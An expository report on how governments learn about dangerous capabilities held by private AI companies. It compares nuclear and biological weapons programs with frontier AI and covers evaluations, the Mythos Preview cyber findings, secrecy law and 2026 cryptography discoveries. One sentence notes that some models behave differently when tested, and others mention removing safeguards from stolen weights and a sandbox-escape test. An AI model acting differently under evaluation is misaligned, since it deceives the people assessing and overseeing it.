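# How governments learn about dangerous AI capabilities that private companies hold

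## State weapons programs and private AI companies compared

Frontier artificial intelligence (AI) companies build models at or near the highest level of general ability. Some of these models have dangerous capabilities, meaning they can do things that could cause mass harm through misuse or loss of control, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping to make a biological weapon. The companies hold most of the hazardous-capability knowledge, which is knowledge of how to produce a dangerous capability or that a given system has one. Governments are responsible for national security but do not build the models, so they have to get this knowledge as outsiders.

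For much of the twentieth century, the most dangerous technical knowledge came mostly from secret programs that states ran themselves, and officials worried about keeping it from leaking rather than finding out about it. Many of the tools governments still use, from classification markings to background checks, took their modern form in those programs.

### How a state keeps a secret

Classification is an official's formal decision that releasing certain information would damage national security. In the United States, the main rules come from a presidential order, the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Officials mark information Confidential if they expect its release to cause damage, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect "exceptionally grave" damage. Only the president, the vice president, certain agency heads, and officials they have authorized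 in writing can make the initial decision to classify information.

To see a classified document, a person must pass a background check, receive a security clearance (an agency's finding that they are eligible), sign a nondisclosure agreement, and need to know the particular information. *Access to Classified Information* (Federal Register, 1995) defines need to know as a judgment, made by whoever already holds the information, that the recipient requires it for a government task. A clearance alone is therefore not enough, and a colleague may properly refuse to tell someone with Top Secret clearance about another project. For the most sensitive work, an agency can set up a special access program limited to a short list of people. It can even restrict access within the office that oversees classification to that office's director.

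Under the order, officials may classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it, a limit that matters a great deal for AI. A contractor or grantee who produces information that seems to need classifying must promptly send it to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide. A company that makes a discovery with its own money, outside any such relationship with the government, has no such duty under the order, and officials can't classify its work. The exception is nuclear weapons information, which the Atomic Energy Act treats as Restricted Data, secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it.

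### The American bomb

The Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, is the standard example of a state producing dangerous knowledge itself. But it began with outsiders telling a government something it did not know. In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with the help of the refugee physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that recent work on uranium made "extremely powerful bombs" conceivable. Roosevelt heard the case in October and set up a committee. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), a history published by the US Department of Energy, the state then took over the field in steps. The Army joined in 1942, General Leslie Groves took command that September, and Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on December 28.

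By the end of the war, Groves and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion on university research and on plants and towns in Tennessee, Washington State and New Mexico. At its peak, the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people.

Private firms did much of the work. Stone & Webster of Boston built the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that separated uranium with giant magnets, and the Tennessee Eastman Corporation ran it. Groves recruited the chemical company DuPont for the plutonium work by appealing to its managers' patriotism, despite some resistance. When a plutonium reactor at Hanford, Washington, kept shutting itself down in 1944, the problem was solved with a large set of extra tubes that DuPont's engineers had put in, although some scientists had complained that the company was too cautious. The state owned the reactor and the plutonium, but the contractor's staff held much of the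 know-how.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, still divides the work this way. The government owns all eight of its sites, and contractors operate them. According to *NNSA Contractor Commuting* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, about 70,000 contractor employees carry out the agency's missions, and 80 to 90 percent of the budget of the NNSA and its parent department typically goes to these contracts. Federal staff work alongside the contractors at every site, set the requirements and judge the performance. Their oversight extends even to commuting. In September 2025 they were reviewing the third version of a plan for commuter buses at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Even so, GAO has kept parts of the department's contract management on its list of high-risk government activities since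 1990 because of inadequate oversight of contractors.

### Owning a program and knowing about it

Officials did not always know what a state-owned weapons program was doing. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, split the work into compartments. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers learned only what they needed for their jobs, could discuss those jobs only with designated supervisors, and could not travel between sites without Groves's permission. He at first wanted the scientists at Los Alamos in uniform, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, but the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, pressed for free discussion within the laboratory and got it. Elsewhere, many people learned what they had been working on only when the radio reported the bombing of Hiroshima.

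Even the leaders of the Manhattan Project did not know about all the relevant work. Late in 1942, the committee in charge of the science discovered that the physicist Arthur Compton was building an experimental reactor at a Chicago sports ground without having told the committee or Groves. Roosevelt had kept the Navy out of the project, so Groves was not up to date on the Navy's uranium research until Oppenheimer wrote to him about it in April 1944. The project later built a plant at Oak Ridge that used the Navy's method.

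In the best-known case, Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee that reviewed defense programs, asked about one of the Manhattan Project's plants in 1943. Secretary of War Henry Stimson warned him off, according to HISTORY.com's *President Truman is briefed on Manhattan Project* (2009). Truman became vice president in January 1945 and was told nothing more while he held that office. According to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Leaders*, he did not learn that the project existed until the day after Roosevelt's death in April. The project was then almost three years old. On April 24, Stimson wrote to ask Truman for a talk about "a highly secret matter" that he had mentioned once but not raised again because the new president was so busy (*Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman*, 1945).

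Stimson and Groves gave Truman the first full briefing the next day. Groves brought a 23-page memorandum, and the meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes. Groves recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he did not like to read papers. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, the historian Wellerstein doubts that anyone could have absorbed so much new material in that time. He also argues, against most scholars, that Truman still misunderstood the plan three months later. Truman wrote in a journal entry of July 25 that the target would be "a purely military one". It is also unclear whether he expected two bombs in quick succession. The telegram that Stimson showed him on July 24 gave dates only for plutonium bombs, the first around August 6 and the second around August 24. It left out the uranium bomb, which was ready at nearly the same time as the first plutonium bomb.

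Soviet intelligence was better informed. It had been receiving reports on the Manhattan Project from the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other agents since the summer of 1942, Gosling writes, which is why Stalin reacted so calmly when Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to him at Potsdam. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that American investigators handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage and more than 1,500 leaks, most of them apparently careless talk. It also says that later secret programs followed the project's model, including its hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

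The state had the right to know about the bomb it was building and the means to enforce that right, but this did not guarantee that its leaders knew everything about the program. Government officials chose to keep Truman ignorant while he was vice president, and could have told him at any time. Once he was president, they could brief him on the whole program in under an hour, though he may not have understood it, because the facts were in government files and the people who knew them worked for the state or under contract to it.

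The Soviet leader knew about the country's biological weapons program, but foreign governments had to find out about it. The program violated the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. The arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg described 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in his testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). They belonged to the ministries of defense, agriculture and health and to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. The cover story lasted until late October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and began to describe the scale of the system, according to the National Security Archive.

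Knowing about the Soviet biological weapons program did not give the British and Americans control over it. Their leaders and diplomats pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close it, without success. Documents from the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner council, show that Gorbachev knew of the program, according to the op-ed in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

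### A frontier AI company

Private companies have led AI development since the current methods took hold, whereas the atomic bomb and the early internet grew out of military research. Egan, Michaels and Withers make this point in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and call AI risk "a public problem in private hands". They expected Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft to invest up to $320 billion in AI in 2025, several times the total inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. By their figures, the private sector owned almost 94 percent of the AI computing power in the United States. The government appears in these accounts mainly as a customer. In July 2025, for example, the Department of Defense awarded leading AI companies contracts of $200 million.

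A private AI company protects its methods as trade secrets. It recruits internationally, and its staff need no government clearance for ordinary work. It makes money by selling businesses and the public access to its models. The secrecy is meant to keep information from competitors, but it also keeps it from government officials. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes frontier AI as relatively opaque to the US government because the government had less of a role in developing it. Washington funded and helped develop earlier technologies, so it could follow them from the start.

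An AI company is more open than a weapons laboratory in one respect, because officials can buy access to the company's products like anyone else and test them. How much officials learn this way depends on what they are testing.

A model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data how to respond to text, images or instructions. Engineers run a training process that adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the program performs well, rather than coding each ability by hand. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. Some developers let anyone download the weights, and these models are called open-weight models. Others keep the weights on their own machines and sell the model's answers. Stealing one of these models means copying a file, and CSET warns that China's government could quickly adapt a stolen model for its own purposes.

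Developers don't program a model's abilities directly, so the company itself has to learn what a model can do through structured tests called evaluations. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, measures how well a model can troubleshoot advanced laboratory work with viruses, which requires knowledge that is useful in medicine but could also help an attacker. Egan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo outperformed 43 percent of experts on the test and that by 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent. Most virologists in a survey had not expected a model to surpass a top team until after 2030. A high score is strong evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers prompted it poorly, because getting a model to show its full ability, called elicitation, takes skill and time.

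Safeguards are the training and filters that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. They also hide the model's capabilities from outside testers, who may see a refusal where the model could otherwise have given a useful answer. By late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had both added stronger biological safeguards to their newest models. An official with an ordinary subscription tests the model with its safeguards in place, while someone who steals the weights may be able to remove them.

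A system card is the document that a company publishes with a model, describing its abilities, tests and risks. It can appear after the model does. Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, published a brief system card three weeks later, and took more than a month to publish fuller safety results. An unreleased model is one that a company has trained but uses only internally, so even paying subscribers cannot access it.

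### The two arrangements side by side

| | US nuclear weapons program | Frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The federal government, which passes most of the money to contractors | Investors and customers, with government as one customer |
| Who owns the results | The government, which also owns the sites | The company, including the weights and the training methods |
| Who decides on secrecy | Officials with classification authority; for nuclear weapons information, also a statute | Company managers, except where law or contract requires disclosure or secrecy |
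| Who may enter | People with a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know | Anyone the company hires or invites; the public can use released models |
| How the head of government finds out | Officials brief the president, though Truman waited 13 days after taking office for a full account | Through company publications and reports, outside tests, company insiders and intelligence agencies |
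| What happens when someone leaves | Classified material stays behind, and the duty of secrecy continues under threat of prosecution | Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law apply; the person may join a rival or found one |

The largest difference is in the fifth row. A president can ask about the state of the nuclear stockpile by giving an order to people who already have the answer and must supply it. But how much a president can learn about the capabilities of a company's newest model depends on what the company has tested, what it has chosen or been required to report, and what others have managed to observe.

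Companies and governments each know relevant things that the other does not, a problem usually called information asymmetry. Company staff know the model, while government specialists know things about nuclear weapons, pathogens and foreign hackers that they cannot freely share. Without that knowledge, a company may not recognize when its model gives a dangerous answer.

Several public bodies try to bring government expertise and private companies' AI models together. CAISI is the US Commerce Department's AI testing center. It was founded as the US AI Safety Institute, renamed in 2025, and reported under the name CAISSI in November 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's AI testing body. The US National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence, protects government codes and networks, and judges which AI models pass a classified threshold of cyber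 capability. Since early 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US nuclear weapons agency, has worked with Anthropic to assess whether the company's models could help someone develop a nuclear weapon. The test requires both Anthropic's model and the secret information the NNSA uses to grade its answers.

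## The forms dangerous knowledge takes and who holds each

The NNSA can test Anthropic's models for nuclear risk only because each organization has something the other lacks. Knowledge of dangerous capabilities takes several forms, and it is possible to have one without the rest. Michael Aaron Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), an article in the CIA's journal, opens with a list of what a country needs to build nuclear weapons. The list includes enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, computing power, processing plants, money, a test site, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. It does not include a bomb design, though Dennis admits the list is incomplete.

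At least eight forms are worth separating, because different people hold them:

| Form | Who holds it in a weapons program | Who holds it in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written designs | Government archives and laboratories; the general principles are public | The company, in its code and notes, though these describe how to train a model and not what it will be able to do |
| Tacit knowledge (skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down) | Designers, machinists and technicians at state-owned sites | Company researchers and engineers, who may leave for a rival |
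| Physical materials | The state, which controls the uranium and plutonium | Mostly companies, which own the computers |
| Model weights | No equivalent; a finished bomb is the nearest thing, and nobody can copy it as a file | The company, or anyone at all if the model is open-weight |
| Training methods | No equivalent; the nearest thing is the production process, which the state and its contractors know | The company, as trade secrets |
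| Elicitation skill | No close equivalent; laboratory staff know how to run and read a weapons test | Company testers, government testing bodies and a few outside groups |
| Evaluation results | The government, which runs the weapons tests | The company, plus outside testers for the tests they run |
| Knowledge of what an attacker would need | Weapons designers and intelligence agencies | Mostly governments, which keep much of it secret |

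### Whether a country could forget how to build a bomb

Secrecy rules protect written designs most directly. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2020) describes an archive dating back to the Manhattan Project, with tens of millions of items, including engineering drawings, films and audio tapes. But the Energy Department's inspector general reported that weapons sites could not always find the drawings of weapons as actually built, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Classified Nuclear Weapon Drawings Missing at Labs*. The general principles have been public for decades. In 1945, the US government published an account of how it made the first atomic bombs.

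The sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his Edinburgh colleague Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, although most experts assumed otherwise because so much about them was in print. Their article, which became a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words. Their example was riding a bicycle, which parents teach by showing rather than with a list of instructions. If building a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, that knowledge would die with the people who had it if work stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations. Their successors would have the drawings but would still have to reinvent much of the weapon.

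In 1942 Oppenheimer thought that about six people could handle the theory of the atomic bomb. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, because he thought designing a bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. Less than three years after the first plans, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The scientists had the basic idea of the bomb from the start, but they spent much of their time on practical problems, such as casting explosives without cracks and learning to shape plutonium, a metal that hardly anyone had handled.

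MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said even the best left out major pieces of physics. They counted a prediction as pretty good if the measured force of the explosion came within 25 percent of it. A new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook of bomb design and given up because the subject was "too dynamic". Interviewees estimated that the United States had only fifty to seventy good designers in the late 1980s.

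The Soviet program is stronger evidence than the interviews because it comes close to being an experiment. Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a diagram and detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists set out to copy it. Even with Stalin's full support, they took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. MacKenzie quotes Yuli Khariton, who led the work, as saying that his team had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Iraq later bought furnaces, presses and high-speed instruments from Western companies, but by 1991 it had no settled design, partly because it lacked skilled people.

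The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged weaknesses in their argument. The Soviet Union was building a plutonium industry at the same time, so we can't infer from the four years how long the design took. Many American designers were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress their own judgment. Most of them had also worked on advanced weapons, which leave less room for error than crude ones. In a newspaper version, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the two accepted that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

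A secret American exercise in the 1960s also counts against them. According to Nautilus, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about the inner workings of nuclear weapons to design a credible one from unclassified sources, and they produced a design. But they did not have to build the weapon, which is what Los Alamos had struggled to do.

The American program lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a classified material used in some warheads. The government closed the plant that made it, and many of the experienced staff retired. When the NNSA later needed Fogbank again to refurbish the W76 warhead, GAO reported that the knowledge was gone because the agency had kept few records, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Staff reconstructed the process from surviving historical records, according to a Los Alamos journal quoted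 in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The NNSA says it has since solved the problems and that the new material is at least as good as the old.

Fogbank supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim that such knowledge can disappear. It is weaker evidence about how hard it would be to recover it after real disarmament, because the NNSA had money, an archive and working weapons laboratories throughout. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of permanently dismantling a weapons complex, alongside its materials and institutions.

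Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University has made a similar argument about biological weapons. Her *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012) argues from past programs, including the American and Soviet ones, that gathering the right information and experts does not guarantee a working weapon. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and surroundings, so they behave unpredictably, and the programs rarely got the results they expected, however much they spent. Her later book of the same name draws on interviews with former weapons scientists.

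Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not think AI removes this barrier, because new tools require new expertise, according to a summary from George Mason University (2024). Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test are some evidence against that view. The best models now outscore most experts on the test, which covers troubleshooting, the kind of help a beginner used to get from an experienced colleague. But a written test can't settle the matter, since the beginner would still have to carry out the advice by hand.

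### Copying a model and building one

The argument from tacit knowledge mostly does not apply to a model's weights. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves used computer programs as an example of something much easier to copy than to write. Soviet scientists needed four years to turn a stolen description into a bomb, whereas a copy of a model's weights works as well as the original. Once many people have downloaded an open-weight model, it will not disappear when the people who built it retire.

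Producing the weights is more like building a bomb. It takes people who know what to try and a great deal of computing power, about 74 percent of which is in the United States, according to Egan and colleagues. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026, traces the model's unusually large gains to specific advances by human researchers. Anthropic based this finding on interviews with the people involved and used it to argue that AI was not yet doubling the speed of the company's progress. It called the interviews its most direct evidence but withheld the details from the public because they would reveal valuable research. It gave some outside reviewers more detail, but the public cannot check the finding.

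More than one company has these skills. By May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's abilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. A month is too short to copy a rival's research from an announcement, so OpenAI had probably already worked out most of what it needed.

Elicitation skill is also partly tacit, and it affects test results. Outside testers who tried an early version of Mythos Preview on cyberattack tasks found that its performance kept rising up to the limit they had set on how much text it could process. On AI research tasks, they ran short of time. Anthropic therefore describes both sets of results as a lower bound. Testers also need the right version of the model. Anthropic keeps a "helpful only" version without safeguards and used it in some of its own risk assessments.

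### Abilities that the builders discover

A weapon is designed for its effect. The physicists of the Manhattan Project calculated that an atomic bomb could be at least a thousand times as powerful as a chemical one before they had built anything. When Teller worried that it might set the atmosphere on fire, they ruled that out by calculation too. Their surprises were mostly about whether a device would work. Livermore's first test, in 1953, was so weak that the tower holding the bomb stayed up.

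AI developers can expect training to improve a model's general skills, such as coding and reasoning, but they cannot calculate which dangerous things the model will be able to do. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced Mythos Preview, attributes the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws to its general strength in coding and reasoning. The company had not explicitly trained it to do this. To learn about such an ability, a developer has to suspect it might exist and build a test for it, and some models behave differently when they are being tested.

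A government may not learn about a dangerous AI capability by asking the company, even if the company answers every question honestly, because a newly trained model may have the capability for days or months before anyone knows. In a weapons program, by contrast, an official who reads the plans learns what the weapon is for before it exists.

### What companies and governments each lack

Egan and colleagues write that a few companies have most of the technical expertise in advanced AI, but know too little about national security to manage the risks to it and have too little business reason to try. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work helps explain why the missing expertise matters. If weapons programs get stuck at particular steps, how dangerous a model's answer is depends on whether it gets someone past one of them. A company can measure how good the answer is, but intelligence agencies are more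 likely to know what a hostile group already has and where earlier programs got stuck, and they can't publish that knowledge as a test.

With software flaws, too, neither the company nor the government can judge the danger well alone. A company that uses its model to find a flaw may not know which military systems contain it, or whether foreign hackers are already using it. Officials may know both but not know that an AI model can now find the flaw in an afternoon.

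### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic saw early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview that the model was likely to be very capable. Before letting staff use it widely, the company held a 24-hour internal review, its first, to check that the model would not damage Anthropic's systems. Staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it.

Anthropic then found that some of its existing tests were too easy. The model solved all 35 standard hacking challenges in all ten attempts, so they could no longer measure its skill. On a harder test, in which a model must reproduce known flaws in real software, it succeeded 83 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the company's previous best model.

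The more alarming results came from ordinary software, in which the model found thousands of serious flaws within weeks that were unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to Anthropic, the model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, write that Anthropic was most concerned that the model could also turn flaws into complete attacks.

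Outside testers confirmed much of this. The model completed a simulated corporate network attack that the testers thought would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other frontier model had done. But the simulated networks had no active defenders. The model also failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial network, and it found no new way to break out of a properly configured and updated test environment.

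Anthropic's leaders began to worry that the model was a national security risk after testers used it to find bugs that normally only the world's best hackers could find, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*. They decided to give it only to selected organizations, for defensive work, although the company's safety policy did not require this. Many of these partners had been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced it on April 7. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations received access.

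US officials learned of the model before the public did. An unnamed company official told reporters that Anthropic had briefed senior people across the government before the limited release, including staff of CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes the co-founder, Jack Clark: "Our position is the government has to know about this stuff". Neither the official's account nor Anthropic's announcement gives a date for the first briefing. It could have come weeks or only days before April 7, and either the officials or the corporate partners could have heard first.

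The briefings prompted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell to meet Wall Street leaders in Washington on the day of the announcement. They urged the leaders to use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

Officials could hear about a capability without being able to check it. Anthropic writes that government organizations were among the outside testers but does not name them. Ten days after the announcement, the Treasury was still trying to get access, and neither Anthropic nor the government had said whether any federal agency had the model, the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic and the government were also in a legal fight over the Pentagon's declaration that the company was a threat to its supply chain. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the White House was still discussing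 access. In June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers for early access to models with advanced cyber abilities, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), and the government restricted Anthropic's next models, according to Fortune (2026).

The British government could check for itself through its AI Security Institute, which ran its own tests of Mythos Preview and called it a step up from earlier models. In May the institute tested a newer version, which completed both of its simulated networks, one in six of ten attempts and the other in three, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. No model had completed the second network before. An official relying on what Anthropic published in April would have had outdated information within about a month.

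## Secrecy law and state takeover as ways to control private discoveries

Anthropic chose to brief officials about Mythos Preview and to restrict the model. A government that does not want to depend on such choices can try to claim legal control over knowledge, even knowledge it did not help produce. The United States has done this with nuclear information since 1946 and, under a 1951 law, with some inventions that people try to patent. In late 2026 it began trying something similar with AI research on code-breaking.

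### Nuclear information that is born secret

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, defines Restricted Data as all data on the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or on the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to decide to classify it. Read literally, the definition covers even a new bomb design that a private physicist works out alone.

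It is a crime to pass on Restricted Data with reason to believe that this will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to do it.

The government does not learn that information exists by making it secret, so Congress added a separate duty to report it. Anyone who makes an invention useful in producing special nuclear material or using atomic energy must describe it to the government within 180 days, unless they file a patent application. This little-known duty is a more useful precedent than the secrecy rule for a government trying to find out what AI companies know.

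Only one court case has tested the born-secret doctrine against the press. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate about nuclear weapons. The government sued, and in March Judge Robert Warren blocked publication with a preliminary injunction.

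Such an order is a prior restraint, which stops speech in advance rather than punishing it afterward, and American courts rarely allow one. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought the bomb article was different because the Pentagon Papers were about past events and because Congress had specifically authorized injunctions to protect Restricted Data. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide but thought it could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He wrote that a mistaken ruling against the government could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

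The injunction lasted about six months. While the magazine appealed, it emerged that the Los Alamos library had kept reports with similar information on its open shelves. On September 16, another Madison paper printed a letter containing much of the article's information, written by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had followed the case. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November.

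No appeals court has decided whether the government can own a secret that a private citizen worked out independently. Warren's preliminary order does not bind other courts, and it relied on a statute about nuclear weapons, so it gives the government little help with AI.

The government has had more success with a company that cooperated. In the 1990s an Australian firm, Silex Systems, developed SILEX, a process for enriching uranium with lasers. It licensed the process to an American enrichment company in 1996, and Australia and the United States signed an agreement on the technology in 1999. In June 2001 the US Department of Energy classified parts of the process as Restricted Data. SILEX is reportedly the only privately developed technology the department has classified this way.

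Silex Systems wanted to sell to the American nuclear industry and needed both governments' permission, so it had good reason to accept the secrecy. The business could also continue under classification, and American regulators licensed a commercial plant in 2012, though its backers never built it. Nobody challenged the classification in court, so the SILEX case doesn't show what would have happened if the company had refused.

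### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers any technology, but only if the inventor applies for a patent. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. The inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce and claim compensation. According to figures that the Federation of American Scientists obtained from the Patent Office, a little over 6,000 orders were in force at the end of fiscal year 2022. Some cover inventions by private individuals without government funding.

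An AI company can avoid this system by not applying for a patent. Frontier companies protect their training methods as trade secrets anyway, and nobody would try to patent a test result showing that a model can hack into a bank.

### The dispute between the NSA and academic cryptographers

The NSA had long dominated American research on cryptography, the mathematics of making and breaking codes. In the 1970s, university researchers began making important discoveries too. In *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, written for a National Academies panel, the policy analyst Mitchel Wallerstein (1982) described the dispute that followed.

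In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers planned a symposium that included papers on powerful new encryption schemes. A member named Joseph Meyer warned the institute in a letter that it and the speakers could face prosecution under the arms export law. Meyer gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The institute held the symposium anyway, and the government took no action. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would back them legally. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work, citing a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted alone.

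The government has used patent law to keep inventions secret. In October 1977, a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later, the Patent Office sent Davida a secrecy order. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he told anyone but federal agents how the device worked. The order gave no reasons and no end date. Three engineers in Seattle also received a secrecy order, for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted both orders in 1978.

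The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's basic research, also agreed to let the NSA review cryptography grant proposals, but said it would ignore objections that came without reasons. In 1980 Inman objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of the RSA encryption system, and suggested that they ask the NSA for money instead. The foundation funded both anyway. Adleman had to report any result that might need classifying and hold it back for up to sixty days while officials decided. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to this wording and negotiated its own. It pointed out that it already sent the NSA its cryptography results when it sent them to other experts for comment.

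According to Wallerstein, the NSA had reason to worry that open publication could lead foreign governments to adopt codes the agency couldn't break or to notice weaknesses in the codes they already used. Publication could also make American codes less safe, and the equipment that used them often stayed in service for decades. But American businesses increasingly depended on electronic communication and needed strong encryption, so too much secrecy could also harm national security.

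A nine-member group that included the NSA's general counsel worked out a compromise in which the NSA would invite authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to journals. An author who disagreed with the agency's comments could appeal to a committee of five, three of them chosen by the president's science adviser, and was free to ignore the result. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members, who had not sought clearances, felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. Davida voted against the compromise, fearing that voluntary review would become compulsory.

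By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with their authors. This is a good record, but the field then had only a few dozen active researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might slip through and do serious damage. Journal papers were also easy to review because their authors wanted to publish them, whereas an AI company can make a breakthrough and never write a paper about it.

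### The 2026 cryptography case

Much of the internet relies on RSA and the newer elliptic-curve cryptography. Both are safe only while certain mathematical problems remain too hard to solve. Experts have known since the 1990s that a large quantum computer could solve these problems, and the US standards agency, NIST, has approved "post-quantum" replacements based on different mathematics.

In 2026, AI models found problems with existing cryptography without a quantum computer. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, and that they had promptly told the government (Anthropic, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that private talks had been going on since the summer. In those talks, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser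 extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency, according to a *New York Times* story based on unnamed sources and summarized by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The date of the request is unclear. Faisal puts it some weeks before early December, whereas Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, puts it in the week of the public warning. The later date is hard to reconcile with Wheatley's statement that Anthropic stopped in October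 and the other two in November.

The public learned of the discoveries on December 2, when the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies said the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). On the same day, the NSA issued a more alarming advisory, which told the operators of classified and military networks to move to post-quantum methods faster. In it, the NSA described the discoveries, together with quantum computing, as "a significant threat" and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

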